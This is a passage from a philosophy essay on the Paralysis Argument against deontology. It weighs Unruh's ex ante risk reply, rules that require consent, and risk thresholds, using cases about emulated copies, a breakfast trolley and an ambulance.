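One critic doubts that even this would be allowed. Someone who helps humanity survive makes it more likely that people will live in the distant future, and some of them may suffer terribly. If harms we cause weigh k times as much as benefits, bringing about a longer future is justified only if it contains more than k times as much benefit as harm. If k is large, preventing human extinction might be wrong.

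I worry that the deontologist would escape paralysis by letting large enough benefits override the constraint she was trying to keep. If reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, it will outweigh one killing on almost any weighting. A copy who believed her research reduced the risk by that much could then claim she was entitled to Copy 7's food.

### When nobody's risk goes up

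A more modest reply is that Copy 3's trip doesn't make anyone's prospects worse. For any particular person in the future, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. This resembles the ex ante argument for a lottery among the copies, which MacAskill and Mogensen reject using a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. The ambulance might improve everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong, for the same reason that the driver may not run over one person to reach five.

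Unruh thinks deontologists can keep the reply and still refuse the ambulance. In one of her cases, a rock lies on the rail of a motorway bridge and will probably fall soon. Ann replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If it kills a driver, Ann has helped to cause a death that would not otherwise have happened. But the drivers already faced the same danger, so her act is very different from putting a rock on an empty rail.

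The clinic's breakfast trolley carries ten identical plates, one for each copy. One plate contains a deadly mushroom, but nobody knows this. Copy 3 bumps into the trolley, the plates slide about, and the deadly one ends up at room 7. Each woman's chance of getting it was 1 in 10 both before and after the bump. If Copy 3 had put the mushroom on the trolley herself, she would have raised everyone's risk from zero to 1 in 10. If she had known about the mushroom and made sure that her own plate was safe, she would have raised the risk for each of the other nine women from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9.

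On this view, the trip for milk is like bumping the trolley. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) concludes that if an act doesn't raise anyone's ex ante risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. That makes k equal to 1 in the sum above, so the difference between driving and staying in bed disappears.

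Someone could object that Copy 3 still knows she will probably have killed somebody. Unruh answers with a case in which a demon forces you either to drive to the supermarket or to pull the trigger of a gun aimed at a sleeping stranger's hand. The gun has so many chambers that it will almost certainly not go off. If the near certainty that driving will lead to a death in the distant future counted in full, you ought to pull the trigger, which seems wrong. Unruh thinks that what we know about victims in general bears more on precautions and compensation than on whether we may act, and Copy 3 can't take precautions for people she knows nothing about.

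Another critic's example supports the same conclusion. You cut in front of a driver who, unknown to you, is on his way to rob a bank, so he robs it a few minutes later than he would have. Without you, that exact robbery wouldn't have happened, but you haven't harmed the people in the bank.

Unruh responds to the ambulance case by arguing that we should compare risks of the same kind of harm. Buying the ambulance makes people more likely to be run over and killed by one, and a better chance of reaching hospital doesn't cancel this, because compensated harm is still harm. The town may buy an ordinary ambulance if it trains its drivers so that accidents become no more common, since nobody would then face a greater risk of any kind of harm. The same reasoning applies to the Dice of Fortuna. Even if the victims came from the same group as the people saved, shaking the box would expose that group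 to a danger it hadn't faced before.

This depends on how finely we sort harms. If we count only deaths, the ambulance seems acceptable. But if we count being hit by a driver who exists because of Copy 3 as a separate kind of harm, her trip raises the risk of it, and paralysis returns. Unruh needs a level of detail in between. "Death in a traffic accident caused by an ambulance" seems natural enough, but I don't know of a rule that would pick out that level of detail in every case. I still think this is the best of the replies, because it identifies what the button, the mystery box and the poisoned well have in common, which is that somebody faces more danger than she otherwise would have.

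It also gives deontologists an answer to Chappell's suspicion that Copy 7 and the strangers of the future differ only in how noticeable they are. Deleting Copy 7 greatly increases her chance of dying, while fetching milk doesn't change the strangers' chances.

### Asking everyone whom a trip affects

A rule against affecting people without their consent is even less workable than a rule against harming them. Under such a rule, Friedman would need his neighbour's permission to strike a match. Copy 3 can't ask the people her trip will affect in two hundred years, because they don't exist yet. The rule would also forbid her to benefit anyone without permission.

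Staying in bed would also affect other people. The supermarket would sell one fewer pint, and the cars she would have delayed would arrive a second earlier. The harm rule at least allowed her to keep still, but a rule that requires consent for every effect would forbid everything she could do, including keeping still, so it needs a limit.

### Two limits on the consent rule

Perhaps an act needs someone's consent only if it goes against a claim she has and the agent can identify her. Copy 3 can identify the neighbour she delays by a second, but he has no claim to an empty road. A woman who dies in a crash in 2230 had a claim not to be killed, but nobody could have identified her on Tuesday.

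This limit would exclude the people who drink from the poisoned well if none of them has been born when Copy 3 adds the chemical. Nobody could have obtained their consent, so its absence can't be what made the act wrong. But a consent rule needn't cover every wrong, and a separate duty not to endanger people can forbid the act.

The limit could also give people a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the clinic wants to delete one of the ten emulated copies, and shuffles the files so that it never learns which one it deletes. It can't identify its victim, but it knows the ten women who each face a 1 in 10 risk of deletion, and it can ask all of them. "Identify" must therefore cover everyone the clinic knows it is putting at risk, not only the woman who dies.

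Another limit would require consent only if an act raises someone's risk of serious harm above some threshold. Unruh considers such a permission for everyday risks, since without one we could hardly use our own bodies and belongings. But she finds that it doesn't solve the paralysis problem by itself, because the chance that a trip eventually leads to someone's death isn't small. So the threshold has to apply to how much the act raises each person's risk, and the trip doesn't detectably raise the risk to anyone in the far future.

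A risk threshold applied to each person separately would still allow too much. If a company ran a million copies and deleted one at random every day, each would face a daily risk of only one in a million. After a year the company would have killed 365 people, perhaps without ever crossing the threshold. We should therefore also add up the increases in risk across people, which in the company's case come to one death a day. The distant effects of a trip for milk add up to zero, because each person is as likely to gain as to lose, so this rule wouldn't forbid such ordinary acts.

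Like the "worse off" test, the risk limit works poorly if Copy 3 deletes Copy 7 five minutes before the clinic was certain to do so. The first limit handles this case better, because Copy 7 still has a claim and Copy 3 knows who she is. It seems sensible to require consent for acts that fall within either limit, and for no others.

Deleting a known copy ordinarily meets both conditions. Copy 3 can ask Copy 7 for her consent. If Copy 3 deletes her instead, she raises Copy 7's chance of dying tonight from almost nothing to certainty, which is above any useful threshold.

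Copy 3 might still say that she will cause thousands of deaths whatever she does, so one more can hardly matter. But deleting Copy 7 also has distant effects, and nobody has any reason to think they will be better or worse than the distant effects of sparing her. Those effects therefore don't favor either choice, while Copy 7's death still counts against deleting her. Insisting that the Paralysis Argument is sound wouldn't help Copy 3 either, because it would then follow that she should leave both the car and Copy 7 alone.
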